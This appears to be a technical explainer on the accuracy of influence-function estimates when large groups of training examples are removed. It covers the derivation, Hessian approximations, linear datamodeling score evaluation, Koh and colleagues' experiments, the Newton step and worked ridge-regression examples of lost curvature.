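# How accurate influence estimates are when large groups of training examples are removed

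## What an influence estimate is and how it is tested

An influence estimate predicts how a machine-learning model would differ if some of its training examples had been left out. Retraining the model without them would measure the difference directly, but every new set of examples would require another training run. The estimate instead uses the trained model's response to a tiny reduction in the examples' weight and extrapolates linearly to their complete removal.

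The technique comes from robust statistics, where Hampel and Jaeckel developed it in the early 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Researchers have since used it to explain individual predictions, find mislabelled data and decide which data are worth training on. Many of these questions concern groups of examples rather than single ones. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of data from one experimental batch, demographic group or crowdworker. Removing such a group can change the training data a lot, and a method built on tiny changes is not guaranteed to be accurate for large ones.

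### From the training objective to the formula

The classical setting is a model whose parameters θ minimise a convex training objective with a single lowest point. The loss on the i-th training example is ℓᵢ(θ), and each example has a weight, normally 1. The objective is the weighted sum of the losses plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², that keeps the parameters small. Removing a group means setting its members' weights to zero and minimising again.

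It helps to do this gradually. Let wᵢ be 1 for examples in the group and 0 for all others, and let t run from 0, where the data are complete, to 1, where the group is gone. Then θ(t) is the parameter vector that minimises

Σᵢ (1 − t·wᵢ) ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The target, f, is the number whose change we want to know, such as the loss on one test example. The actual effect of removing the group is f(θ(1)) − f(θ(0)), and computing it requires retraining. When the group is a single example, this is the leave-one-out effect. If the target is the loss on a test example, a positive effect means that the model does worse on that example without the group.

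The influence estimate replaces the retraining with three steps.

1. Differentiate the trained parameters with respect to t. At a minimum the gradient of the objective is zero, and this holds for every t, so its derivative in t is zero too. At t = 0 that condition reads H·θ′(0) − g = 0, where g is the sum of the loss gradients of the group's members and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. Hence θ′(0) = H⁻¹g. Where the objective curves steeply the parameters barely move, and where it is flat they move a long way.
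2. Multiply by the gradient of the target. By the chain rule, the target changes at the rate ∇fᵀH⁻¹g as the group starts to lose weight.
3. Extrapolate. Assume that this rate holds all the way from t = 0 to t = 1. The predicted effect is then the rate itself:

predicted effect = ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ g

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that the formula contains two separate linear approximations. One approximates the path that the parameters follow as the group loses weight, and the other approximates the target as a function of the parameters. For some targets, such as the raw output of a linear model on a test point, only the first can introduce error, because the target is already a linear function of θ.

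In many papers, the formula has a minus sign because it estimates the effect of increasing an example's weight. To first order, adding and removing an example have equal and opposite effects, so the two versions contain the same information.

### Why predictions add up and actual effects do not

In the formula, ∇f and H⁻¹ are the same for every group. Only g changes, and g is a sum over the group's members, so the predicted effect of a group is exactly the sum of the predicted effects of its members. The method therefore takes little computation. One product of H⁻¹ with ∇f serves for all training examples, each example then needs one dot product with its own gradient, and adding the results for a group's members gives the estimate for that group.

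The prediction for a group is the sum of the predictions for its members only if the target stays fixed. Koh and colleagues also study self-loss, the loss on the removed examples themselves, and this target changes with the group. The gradient of self-loss is g, so the prediction becomes gᵀH⁻¹g, which has cross terms between members.

Influence estimates are additive because they use a straight-line approximation, as Heo and colleagues stress, but the actual effect of removing a group need not be additive. Suppose a single number is fitted by least squares, with no penalty, to ten readings, eight of them 0 and two of them 10. The best fit is the mean, 2, which is also the target in this example. Removing one of the 10s lowers the mean to 1.11, a change of −0.89. Removing both lowers it to 0, a change of −2, although the two leave-one-out effects sum to only −1.78. The remaining −0.22 is the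 interaction, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. It arises because, after one 10 is removed, the other still raises the mean.

The formula gives −0.8 for each of the two readings (a gradient of 2 − 10 = −8, divided by a curvature of 10), and so −1.6 for the pair. The estimate is close for one reading and further off for two. Koh and colleagues describe a worrying version of this problem, in which removing any one example from a cluster of similar ones would hardly change the model, but removing the whole cluster would change it a great deal.

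### Approximating the Hessian in large models

In a large neural network the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it too large to invert exactly. It may not have an inverse, since many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, and some of its curvatures may be negative, because developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values and so has no negative curvature. It also adds damping, a positive constant on the diagonal that makes every curvature positive. With these changes, the result approximates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), a more local adjustment of the trained model, rather than retraining.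 The paper inverts the matrix with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which handles each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs do. EK-FAC uses the eigenvectors of these small matrices to find directions for the whole layer, re-measures the curvature along each direction, and adds the damping constant to each value. Grosse and colleagues applied this method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, but only to the multilayer-perceptron layers, with attention held fixed. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) instead shrinks each example's gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which yields a far shorter vector while roughly preserving the inner products between examples. It then inverts the small matrix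 that these short vectors form and averages over several trained models.

An estimate for a neural network can thus be wrong because the straight line poorly predicts the effect of full removal, or because the approximate Hessian gives the line the wrong slope.

### Errors, ranks and three invented groups

To test an estimate, researchers pick several groups of training examples, retrain the model without each one in turn, and compare the predicted effects with the actual effects. Absolute error is the size of the difference, in the units of the target. Relative error is that difference as a fraction of the actual effect. Spearman correlation compares only how the predicted and actual effects rank the groups, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

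These measures can disagree completely. Suppose removing groups A, B and C raises a test loss by the amounts in the second column below, and we use two methods to predict these increases.

| Group | Actual effect | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Method 1 ranks the groups perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 1, but every one of its predictions is ten times too small. Method 2 is never off by more than 0.06, but it swaps B and C in the ranking, so its correlation is only 0.5. Method 1 is better for finding which group matters most to the test loss, or for deciding in what order to inspect the groups. But it would mislead someone who may remove B only if the loss rises by less than 0.1, because it predicts a rise of 0.02 and the real rise is 0.20. Retraining once would show that the predictions are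 ten times too small, and they could all be corrected because the factor is the same for every group. If the factor varied between groups, the ranking could still be perfect, but no single rescaling would correct the predictions.

Errors of this size occur in practice. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compared several methods on image classifiers and language models, and found the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC so far from the right order of magnitude that they rescaled them to fit on the same plot as the measured losses. (In those experiments the ranking was poor as well.)

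### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues proposed what has become the standard test, the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Their procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training set, each half its size.
2. Train five models on each subset with different random seeds, and average their outputs on a given test example.
3. For each subset, add up the method's scores for the examples it contains. That sum is the prediction.
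4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and averaged outputs across the 100 subsets, then average the result over 2,000 test examples.

The sum covers the examples that stay in, but summing the predicted effects of leaving out the others would give the same ranking, because the total over the whole training set is fixed. Most of the computation goes into retraining. With M subsets and R seeds, the test needs M × R training runs, as *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) explains for the same procedure. The original version takes 500 runs, which limits the test to fairly small models.

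The LDS would give Method 1 above a perfect score because it is a rank correlation. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats it as a measure of how useful additive scores are for ranking, so it reports removal effects by root-mean-square error instead. The name also implies that the prediction is a sum of individual scores. Heo and colleagues, whose estimator is not such a sum, run nearly the same comparison and call it a Spearman correlation.

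The LDS is also limited by its use of random subsets, since a random half of a dataset still looks much like the whole. Koh and colleagues argue that removing even a large random group should change the parameters little, and that the hard test is removing a coherent group, whose members share a source, a topic or a feature. They therefore built most of their test groups from examples that resemble one another or that all push a test loss in the same direction. A high LDS does not by itself show how accurate a method would be on such groups.

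Training noise also lowers the measured correlation. Two models trained on identical data with different seeds give different outputs, and no attribution method can predict that difference from the data. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reports the ratio of the variance caused by this noise to the variance caused by the choice of subset. The median ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Averaging over R seeds reduces the noise, but the correlation is still divided by √(1 + ratio/R). With five seeds, a flawless predictor would reach only about 0.77 on the image task, compared with 0.98 on the question-answering task. (The formula is for Pearson correlation; Spearman correlation shrinks in a similar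 way.) Two methods tested on the same retrained models can still be compared fairly, but the difference between an LDS of 0.5 on one dataset and 0.6 on another means much less, because the amount of noise may differ.

Vary and colleagues show that estimating the noise and subtracting it can correct this bias with as few as two seeds per subset. Using too few subsets also biases the score. With a correction for this second bias, the score on CIFAR-10 was as accurate with 32 subsets as it was with 96 uncorrected.

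Ilyas and Engstrom deal with the noise differently, by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data so that the same training set always yields the same model. They then measure the LDS after dropping between 1% and 20% of the examples at random. Their scores concern what one specific model would have become, whereas those of Park and colleagues concern what the training procedure would produce on average, and any comparison of the two should account for this difference.

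### Three views of the error

Researchers agree that influence estimates for large groups of training examples can be very inaccurate, but they disagree about how much this matters and what causes the error.

Koh and colleagues argue that the estimates remain useful because they rank large groups in nearly the right order of effect, even though the predicted effects are often much too small.

Some researchers, including Heo and colleagues, attribute the errors in influence estimates to the higher-order terms that a linear approximation leaves out. They try to restore these terms by modeling interactions between examples or by using the Newton step, which takes into account the curvature of the loss on the remaining data.

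Ilyas and Engstrom trace the main error for neural networks to the slope of the line, which the usual approximations get wrong. They compute the slope exactly as a metagradient, a derivative taken through the whole training run.

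## The case that first-order estimates rank groups well enough

Many uses of influence estimates only require ranking the groups, for example to choose which data source to check first or to decide which contributor's data mattered most.

In the previous section's example, the mean of ten readings, the predictions are too small but can still rank groups correctly. For a mean, the actual effect of removing a group equals the predicted effect divided by the fraction of the data that remains: −0.8 / 0.9 = −0.89 for one reading, and −1.6 / 0.8 = −2 for two. This fraction is the same for groups of the same size, so the estimate ranks them correctly. It can misrank groups of different sizes, but if no group holds more than a quarter of the data, the actual effect is at most 4/3 of the predicted effect. The estimate can then misrank two groups that shift the mean in the same direction only if the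 larger prediction is less than 4/3 of the smaller.

First-order estimates won't necessarily rank groups as well for other models as they do for a mean. Koh and colleagues retrained simple classifiers more than 8,000 times and argued that the estimates often do as well for them.

### From single observations to large groups

The influence estimate began as a way to study single observations. The jackknife estimates the variance and bias of a statistical estimate by recomputing it with each observation left out in turn. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), a Bell Laboratories memorandum, replaced the omission with a vanishingly small reduction in the observation's weight, and its title is still the name of the resulting approximation. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) used essentially the same derivative to study how robust an estimator is to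 small changes.

Some older work suggests that the approximation might also be useful for larger changes. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, developed measures for finding the outlying and extreme observations that a logistic regression is sensitive to. Koh and colleagues report that he noted that influence tends to be conservative, and that a 1986 textbook by Hampel and others described "bold extrapolations" as often still useful.

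Formal guarantees cover only small changes. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, proved a bound that holds for a fixed dataset and any reweighting of it. Let δ be the most that the reweighting can change the average gradient or the average Hessian, over all the parameter values that the model may take. If the losses are smooth enough, the Hessian stays safely invertible, and δ is below a certain threshold, then

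‖estimated parameters − retrained parameters‖ ≤ C·δ²

The constant C grows with the number of parameters, how quickly the Hessian changes, and how close the Hessian is to having no inverse. Because δ is squared, halving the change to the data cuts the error bound to a quarter, while the effect itself falls by only about half. For small changes, the error is therefore small even relative to the effect.

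When k of N examples are removed, δ is at most k/N times the largest gradient or Hessian of any single example. If k stays fixed as the dataset grows, the error goes to zero, and it does so as fast as 1/N² if the gradients are bounded. If a fixed fraction of the data is removed instead, k grows with N and δ need not shrink, so a larger dataset does not improve the guarantee. The theorem gives no bound when δ is above the threshold.

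Giordano and colleagues also found that the estimate was too low in practice when they used it to approximate cross-validation, which measures a model's error on data left out of training. On 50 simulated datasets, for both logistic and Poisson regression, the approximation consistently gave a lower error than exact leave-one-out cross-validation, though the gap was small compared with how much both improved on the training error. They found a similar shortfall when they clustered gene-expression data from mice. Influence estimates were thus already known to be too low for small removals, but nobody had systematically tested them on removals of a tenth or a quarter of the data.

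### What Koh and colleagues tested

Koh and colleagues trained logistic regression models on five datasets, using softmax regression for those with more than two classes. They chose the strength of the penalty on large parameters by cross-validation.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predict hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 | 68.2% |
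| Enron | Detect spam | 4,137 | 3,289 | 96.1% |
| Dogfish | Tell dogs from fish in images | 1,800 | 2,048 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 | 92.1% |
| CDR | Decide whether a text says that a chemical causes a disease | 24,177 | 328 | 67.4% |

To make the approximation as inaccurate as possible, they built groups in seven ways, most of which produce coherent groups:

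1. examples with similar values on one randomly chosen feature;
2. examples from the same cluster, with clusters based on the features;
3. examples from the same cluster, with clusters based on the loss gradients;
4. a random sample from one class;
5. a random sample from the whole dataset;
6. examples with large positive influence on the loss of one test example;
7. examples with large negative influence on that loss.

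Each of the first five methods supplied one group at each of 100 sizes, evenly spaced from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. That made 500 groups. For the two methods based on influence, Koh and colleagues used six test examples, three random ones and the three with the highest loss, and built 100 groups in each direction for each of them. This added 1,200 groups, for a total of 1,700 per dataset. (MNIST had slightly fewer, because no digit makes up enough of the data to supply the largest single-class groups.)

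A large group selected by influence has to include examples from further down the influence ranking, so its members have less influence on average than those of a small group drawn from the very top. If every group came from the top, the effect of size would be hard to separate from the effect of average influence. Koh and colleagues therefore drew some small groups from only the top 3.75% of the ranking and others from the top 15% or 37.5%.

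They then retrained the model once without each group and measured three targets: the model's raw score on a test example, the loss on that example, and the self-loss. They left out the raw score for MNIST because a model with ten classes has no single score. Across all datasets and targets, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the absolute and relative errors were often large. The main results are for the test example with the highest loss, but predicted and actual effects on the raw score also correlated well for test examples with typical losses. The pattern held over a wide range of penalties, and the correlation generally rose with stronger penalties.

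A correlation of 0.95 is strong evidence that the estimates get the broad order right, but weaker evidence that they correctly order groups with similar effects. The groups varied a hundredfold in size, and Koh and colleagues deliberately included some that raise a test loss and others that lower it. A method can achieve a high correlation on such a collection largely by distinguishing large groups from small ones and helpful groups from harmful ones. The order of two groups with similar sizes and predicted effects is therefore less certain than the correlation suggests.

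Of the 1,700 groups, 1,200 were selected using the influence estimate. Those groups are a fair test of whether a large predicted effect means a large actual one, but they are less suited to finding groups with a small predicted effect and a large actual one. The other 500 are more informative for that purpose.

### Why the predictions are usually too small

Predicted effects in these experiments usually had the right sign but were smaller than the actual effects. The one exception was that predictions could be too large when removing a group lowered the loss on a test example.

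The shape of the loss explains the exception. An influence estimate follows the tangent to the test loss at the trained parameters, and a convex loss always lies above its tangent. The estimate therefore understates the rise when removing a group raises the loss, and overstates the drop when removing a group lowers it. Because the tangent keeps falling where the loss flattens out, a test example with a loss of 0.3 could have a predicted effect of −0.5, which is impossible because the loss cannot go below zero.

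For a classifier with two classes, this bending changes the sizes of the effects but not their order. The loss on a test example depends only on the model's raw score for it, and always falls as the score moves towards the correct class. The groups therefore rank the same whether the target is the score or the loss, as Koh and colleagues point out, and the rank correlation is the same too. Better magnitudes can be had by using influence to estimate the new parameters and then computing the test loss at those parameters. This takes more computation, because each group needs its own evaluation, and it did little to improve predictions of self-loss.

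Koh and colleagues suggest that the prediction could serve as an approximate lower bound on the actual effect of removing a group. Suppose a developer will accept a rise of at most 0.1 in a test loss. If the predicted rise is 0.2, the developer can probably rule out the removal without retraining. If it is 0.05, the developer can't tell whether the removal is acceptable, because the actual rise may be several times larger. When a group is added instead, influence tends to overestimate the effect.

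### Groups that arise naturally

Koh and colleagues also tested groups they had not constructed themselves. In CDR, the chemical and disease dataset, the labels come from 28 labelling functions, simple rules derived from people's written explanations of their own labels. Each function can give only one of the two labels, and abstains when its rule does not apply. The training set contained one copy of a text for each function that labelled it, with the weight divided equally among the copies, and removing a function meant removing its copies.

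The predicted and actual effects of the labelling functions on overall test loss had a Spearman correlation of 1. However, the functions were probably easy to rank, because those that labelled more texts had more influence, whereas the accuracy of their labels made no visible difference. The number of labels matters partly because removing a function with many labels shifts the balance between the two classes, which helps the model on one class and hurts it on the other. Counting each function's labels might have produced nearly the same order. The test also kept the selected features fixed, although in practice removing data could change which features the model uses.

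The other case was MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair, and the examples from each of the 380 workers formed one group. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was lower, from 0.77 to 0.86. This result is arguably better evidence for the ranking view than the perfect score on CDR, because the number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence, so the estimates must have reflected something besides group size.

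One worker had written 35,000 examples, about 9% of the training set. Koh and colleagues found that this worker had negative influence and retrained the model without those examples to check. They present the result as confirmation but describe its direction inconsistently. They write in the main text that overall test performance became worse without the examples, but in the appendix they write that the worker's examples had lowered performance on many genres of text, in which case removing them should have helped.

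Influence also showed that most workers either helped the model on genres such as fiction and face-to-face conversation and hurt it on others, including travel writing and government documents, or did the reverse. The size of each worker's contribution would not have revealed this pattern. The model was weak, though. It represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors and reached 50.4% accuracy on a task with three possible answers, while the neural network that the creators of MultiNLI had built on similar features reached 64.7%. Koh and colleagues leave for further work the question of what makes a worker's examples useful, especially to better models.

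### The limits that Koh and colleagues set

Koh and colleagues tested only convex models and listed whether the results carry over to neural networks as an open question. They also asked how much the high correlations depended on their choice of models, datasets and groups.

They also do not offer a general guarantee for convex models. Their theory allows a much looser relation between predicted and actual effects than they observed, and they constructed artificial datasets on which the estimates rank groups badly. They conclude that real datasets must have some property that keeps the order largely intact, but they do not identify it, so a user cannot check in advance whether a new dataset has it.

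### Choosing training data for language models

Developers of language models can use group influence estimates to decide how much text from each domain to include in a pretraining corpus, which affects what the model learns. This use does not require exact magnitudes. *TiKMiX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance, divides a web corpus into 26 domains, estimates the influence of each domain as a whole, and uses the results to adjust the mixture during training.

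1. Add up the loss gradients of a sample from one domain, and use the inverse Hessian to estimate how giving that domain more weight would change the model's performance on a validation task.
2. Repeat this for every domain and every task, which gives a table of influences.
3. For any candidate mixture, predict the benefit to each task by adding up the domains' influences, weighted by their proportions.
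4. Choose the mixture with the best combination of total benefit, even benefits across tasks, and diversity of domains. No task may have a smaller predicted benefit than under the previous mixture.

Wang and colleagues argue that adding up the scores of individual examples misses the interactions between them, but their own measure, Group Influence, is the ordinary additive influence estimate with the sign reversed. It saves computation because scoring a whole domain takes only one product with the inverse Hessian.

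The method divides the predicted benefit for each task by the largest influence that any domain has on that task, so if every prediction for a task were too large or too small by the same factor, the chosen mixture would be the same. But the best proportions depend on how much more one domain helps than another, so an error that varied between domains could change the mixture even if the ranking were perfect.

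In the most direct check, Wang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens from each of ten data mixtures, then compared each mixture's total predicted influence with the model's average benchmark score. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.789. That is encouraging, but with ten points the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.95.

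The TiKMiX paper also took 254 variations on one mixture and compared the influence measured on a sample of each with the weighted sum of the influences of its domains. The correlations were between 0.845 and 0.931 on three benchmarks. Both quantities are influence estimates, and the formula is additive by construction, so a high correlation would be expected even if the estimates predicted the results of training poorly. A version of the method called TiKMiX-M has the same weakness, because it fits a regression model to the estimated influences of many mixtures to capture interactions between domains, and not to the results of training on those mixtures.

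After training on 1 trillion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model averaged 45.5 on nine benchmarks with the basic method and 45.9 with TiKMiX-M. It averaged 43.9 with RegMix, an earlier method that uses small trial models to fix the mixture in advance. The basic method needed about a fifth as much computation as RegMix to choose its mixture. At 7 billion parameters, the advantage over RegMix shrank to less than one point, and RegMix did better on three of the eight benchmarks reported.

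Some of the gain could come from changing the mixture during training, regardless of which signal guides the changes. But when Wang and colleagues used the model's losses instead of influence, the average at 1 billion parameters was at most 44.3, so influence seems to be a useful guide to which domains a model should see more of. These experiments changed the proportions of domains for later training, but did not measure what happens when a domain is removed and the model is retrained from the start.

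## Why the error grows with the group

Removing training examples takes away their push on the parameters and the curvature they added to the training objective, which kept the parameters from moving far. The influence estimate accounts for the lost push but not the lost curvature. This omission hardly matters for one example in a large dataset, but it can make the predicted effect too small by a factor of ten or more when the removed group supplies most of the data on some feature.

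### The Newton step

The Newton step is an estimate that accounts for the lost curvature. As before, let g be the sum of the group's loss gradients and H the Hessian of the full objective, including the penalty. Let G be the group's part of H, which is the sum of the second derivatives of its members' losses.

1. Find the gradient of the new objective at the old parameters. The gradient of the full objective is zero there, and the group contributes g to it, so everything else contributes −g.
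2. Find the curvature of the new objective at the same point, which is H − G.
3. Treat the new objective as a quadratic with that gradient and that curvature, and move to its lowest point.

The two estimates of the parameter change are then

influence: H⁻¹ g

Newton step: (H − G)⁻¹ g

The influence estimate differs from the Newton step only in the matrix it inverts, which is the curvature of all the data instead of the curvature of the data that remain. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, trace this difference to the objective behind the influence estimate, in which the group appears only as a linear term, so removing it does not change the curvature.

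If every loss is quadratic, as in least squares, the new objective is also quadratic and the Newton step gives exactly the retrained parameters. For other losses the step is an approximation, because the curvature changes as the parameters move, but it can still be a good one. According to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), Pregibon noticed as early as 1981 that the step was remarkably accurate for removing single observations from a logistic regression.

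Using H − G takes more computation than using H, because H − G differs for each group and needs a new inverse each time, whereas one inverse of H serves every group. For single examples, the extra computation often makes little difference to the estimate. *Approximate Cross-validation* (2020) proves that, under suitable conditions, the two methods give nearly the same estimate of leave-one-out error.

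### The group's share of the curvature

Take a model with one parameter and total curvature h, and suppose that the group supplies a fraction s of it. Influence moves the parameter by g/h. The Newton step moves it by g/((1 − s)h), because only that much curvature is left. Influence is therefore too small by a factor of

1/(1 − s)

The factor is 1.01 when s is 0.01, 2 when s is 0.5, and 10 when s is 0.9. It rises slowly at first and then very fast, so doubling s from 0.45 to 0.9 raises the factor from 1.8 to 10. The rule for the mean of ten readings is a special case where each reading supplies an equal share of the curvature.

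With many parameters, a group's share of the curvature, s, varies by direction. One can always choose a set of directions so that the Newton step along each one equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − s for that direction. A random tenth of a large dataset typically has about a tenth of the data's curvature in every direction, so the Newton step is about 1.1 times the influence estimate along each one. A coherent group of the same size may have almost none of the curvature in most directions and nearly all of it in the few that distinguish its topic or source. The error therefore depends on which examples are removed as well as how many.

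For a single example in a linear or logistic regression, the older name for this share is leverage. *Approximate Cross-Validation with Low-Rank Data in High Dimensions* (2020) derives the denominator 1 − s for this case from the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse of a matrix after a change in one direction. In logistic regression, the leverage is p(1 − p)·xᵀH⁻¹x, where x is the example's feature vector and p is the predicted probability. An example therefore has high leverage if the model is unsure about it and its features point in a direction where the total curvature is low. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) notes that the exact leave-one-out effect also depends on the curvature from the other examples.

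The leverages of all the examples add up to at most the number of parameters, so the average leverage is small when examples far outnumber parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins varied the ratio of examples to parameters by training logistic regressions with 512 features on smaller and smaller samples of film reviews. Influence estimates were accurate when the sample was much larger than the number of features and got worse as the sample shrank, while the Newton step stayed close to the results of retraining.

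### A worked example

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights. In this example, a ridge regression model has 1,000 training examples, all with label 1. Of these, 990 have only feature A and the other 10 have only feature B, and the feature that is present always has value 1. The loss on an example is half the squared residual, and the penalty strength λ is 1.

No example has both features, so the two weights do not affect each other. A feature with m examples gets the weight m/(m + 1), and the curvature in its direction is m + 1. The weight is 990/991 ≈ 0.999 for A and 10/11 ≈ 0.909 for B.

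If one B example is removed, g is −1/11, because the model's residual on that example is 1/11. Dividing g by the curvature of 11 gives a predicted change of −0.0083 in B's weight. Retraining moves the weight from 10/11 to 9/10, a change of −0.0091. The table continues the calculation for larger groups.

| Examples removed | Predicted change in weight | Actual change in weight | Actual ÷ predicted |
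|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with B | −0.0083 | −0.0091 | 1.1 |
| 5 with B | −0.041 | −0.076 | 1.8 |
| 9 with B | −0.074 | −0.409 | 5.5 |
| 10 with B | −0.083 | −0.909 | 11 |
| 10 with A | −0.0000102 | −0.0000103 | 1.01 |

The last two groups each hold 1% of the training data. The prediction for the ten A examples is accurate to within about 1%, because they supply about 1% of the curvature in A's direction. The ten B examples supply 10/11 of the curvature in B's direction. Removing them leaves only the penalty's curvature in that direction, so the prediction is eleven times too small.

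Better estimates for the individual examples would not reduce the error much. The exact leave-one-out effect of each B example is −0.0091, so the ten effects sum to −0.091, a tenth of the joint effect. Each example seems almost redundant while the other nine remain. If the examples are removed one at a time, with retraining after each removal, the first removal lowers the weight by 0.009 and the last by 0.5.

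Statisticians call this problem masking, in which one outlier hides the effect of another. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) studied it in ordinary least squares in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, asking whether removing a group of less than 1% of the data could reverse the sign of a coefficient. Several approximations, including one that adds up exact leave-one-out effects, failed to find such groups when they existed. Some failed even in regressions with one variable and an intercept. One arrangement that caused failures was a small clump of points far from the rest of the data.

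### Why adding a group has the opposite error

The influence estimate also ignores the curvature that new examples add. If the new group's curvature is r times the existing curvature, the Newton step is the influence estimate divided by 1 + r, so in this case the estimate is too large.

Suppose ten more B examples with label 1 join the existing ten. The predicted change in B's weight is +0.083, but the weight rises only from 10/11 to 20/21, or by 0.043. The error is much larger if the training data contain no B examples. B's weight is then 0, the curvature in that direction is the penalty of 1, and each new example has a gradient of −1. The predicted rise from adding ten examples is therefore 10, but the actual rise is 0.909. For the original ten examples, the estimate is thus eleven times too small when they are removed from the full data and eleven times too large when they are added back.

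In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) estimated how dropping or adding votes would change leaderboards that rank language models by pairwise comparisons. Because dropping or adding a whole vote is not an infinitesimal change, they refined their influence scores with a Newton step that partly accounts for the change in curvature.

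### Three sources of error

Koh and colleagues express the actual effect minus the predicted effect as the sum of three parts. The symbol Δ denotes the Newton step.

1. The Newton error is the actual effect minus the effect of moving the parameters by Δ. It comes from changes in the curvature of the loss as the parameters move.
2. The lost-curvature error is ∇fᵀ[(H − G)⁻¹ − H⁻¹]g, the result of inverting the curvature of all the data instead of the curvature of what remains.
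3. The target-curvature error is ½Δᵀ(∇²f)Δ plus a higher-order remainder, and comes from treating the target f as a straight line.

Heo and colleagues distinguish two linear approximations. Approximating the parameters' path as linear produces the Newton error and the lost-curvature error, and approximating the target as linear produces the rest of the error.

In the ridge example, if the target is the loss on a test example that has only feature B and label 1, removing all ten B examples raises the loss by 0.4959. The predicted increase is 0.0075, which is 66 times too small, whereas the estimate for the weight was eleven times too small. The Newton error is zero because the training loss is quadratic. Lost curvature accounts for 0.0751 of the difference between the actual and predicted increases, and the curvature of the target accounts for 0.4132.

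The two errors have the same sign when a removal raises a test loss, but they usually have opposite signs when it lowers one. In the second case, ignoring the lost curvature makes the predicted drop too small, while ignoring the convexity of the loss makes it too large.

### How large the Newton error can be

Koh and colleagues bound the Newton error by a quantity that grows with the square of the number of examples removed, the square of the largest gradient, the rate at which the curvature changes, the size of the dataset, and how sensitive the target is to the parameters. The bound falls with the cube of the smallest curvature in the objective. On their data the error was far below this bound. They left out MNIST and MultiNLI, which would have required too much computation, but on most of the other datasets the Newton step closely matched retraining. Most of the error in the influence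 estimate on those datasets therefore came from lost curvature or from the target, and very little from the Newton error. The Newton error was larger on the hospital-readmission data.

The bound cannot explain this accuracy, because its denominator is tiny when the penalty is weak. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) point out in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that bounds of this type get worse as the dataset grows when the penalty is tuned for test performance. They proved a new bound that requires the remaining loss to be well behaved only near the Newton step, not at every parameter value.

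They then worked out the size of the errors for logistic regression with Gaussian features, where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of parameters and k is the number of examples removed. The results hold up to logarithmic factors when k and d are both much smaller than √n.

| Group removed | Newton step compared with retraining | Influence compared with Newton step |
|---|---|---|
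| Random | kd/n² | (k^1.5·d^0.5 + k^0.5·d^1.5)/n² |
| Worst possible | (k² + kd)/n² | (k² + k^0.5·d^1.5)/n² |

For a random group, the parameter change is about √(kd)/n. Dividing the top-right entry by this gives a relative error of about (k + d)/n for influence. Both terms are shares of the curvature. The first, k/n, is the whole group's share in a typical direction, and the second, d/n, is the average leverage of one example.

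The Newton step's advantage is less certain for the worst possible group. If the model has many more parameters than examples to remove, the Newton step is more accurate by a factor of about √(d/k). If the group is much larger than the number of parameters, both columns come to k²/n², and the result no longer shows that the Newton step is better. With Gaussian features and so few removals, no group has a large share of the curvature in any direction, so the theorem also does not cover cases like the ten B examples.

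### Bounds on the lost curvature

A penalty of strength λ adds λ to the curvature in every direction, and removing examples doesn't change this amount. If σ is the largest curvature of the training losses without the penalty, no group's share s can exceed σ/(σ + λ), so the factor 1/(1 − s) cannot exceed 1 + σ/λ. In the ridge example, σ is 990 and λ is 1, so the limit is 991, and the factor reaches it when all 990 A examples are removed.

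Koh and colleagues turn this limit into bounds on the predicted effect for two cases.

Apart from a third-order remainder, the Newton step's estimate of the effect on self-loss (the loss on the removed examples) is between 1 and 1 + 3σ/(2λ) + σ²/(2λ²) times the effect that influence predicts. Influence generally underestimates this effect because neither the lost-curvature error nor the leading part of the target-curvature error can be negative. Koh and colleagues use this to explain Giordano and colleagues' finding that influence gave cross-validation errors that were too low. The ten B examples supply a curvature of 10, and setting σ = 10 in the formula gives 66, exactly the factor by which influence underestimates the effect on their self-loss.

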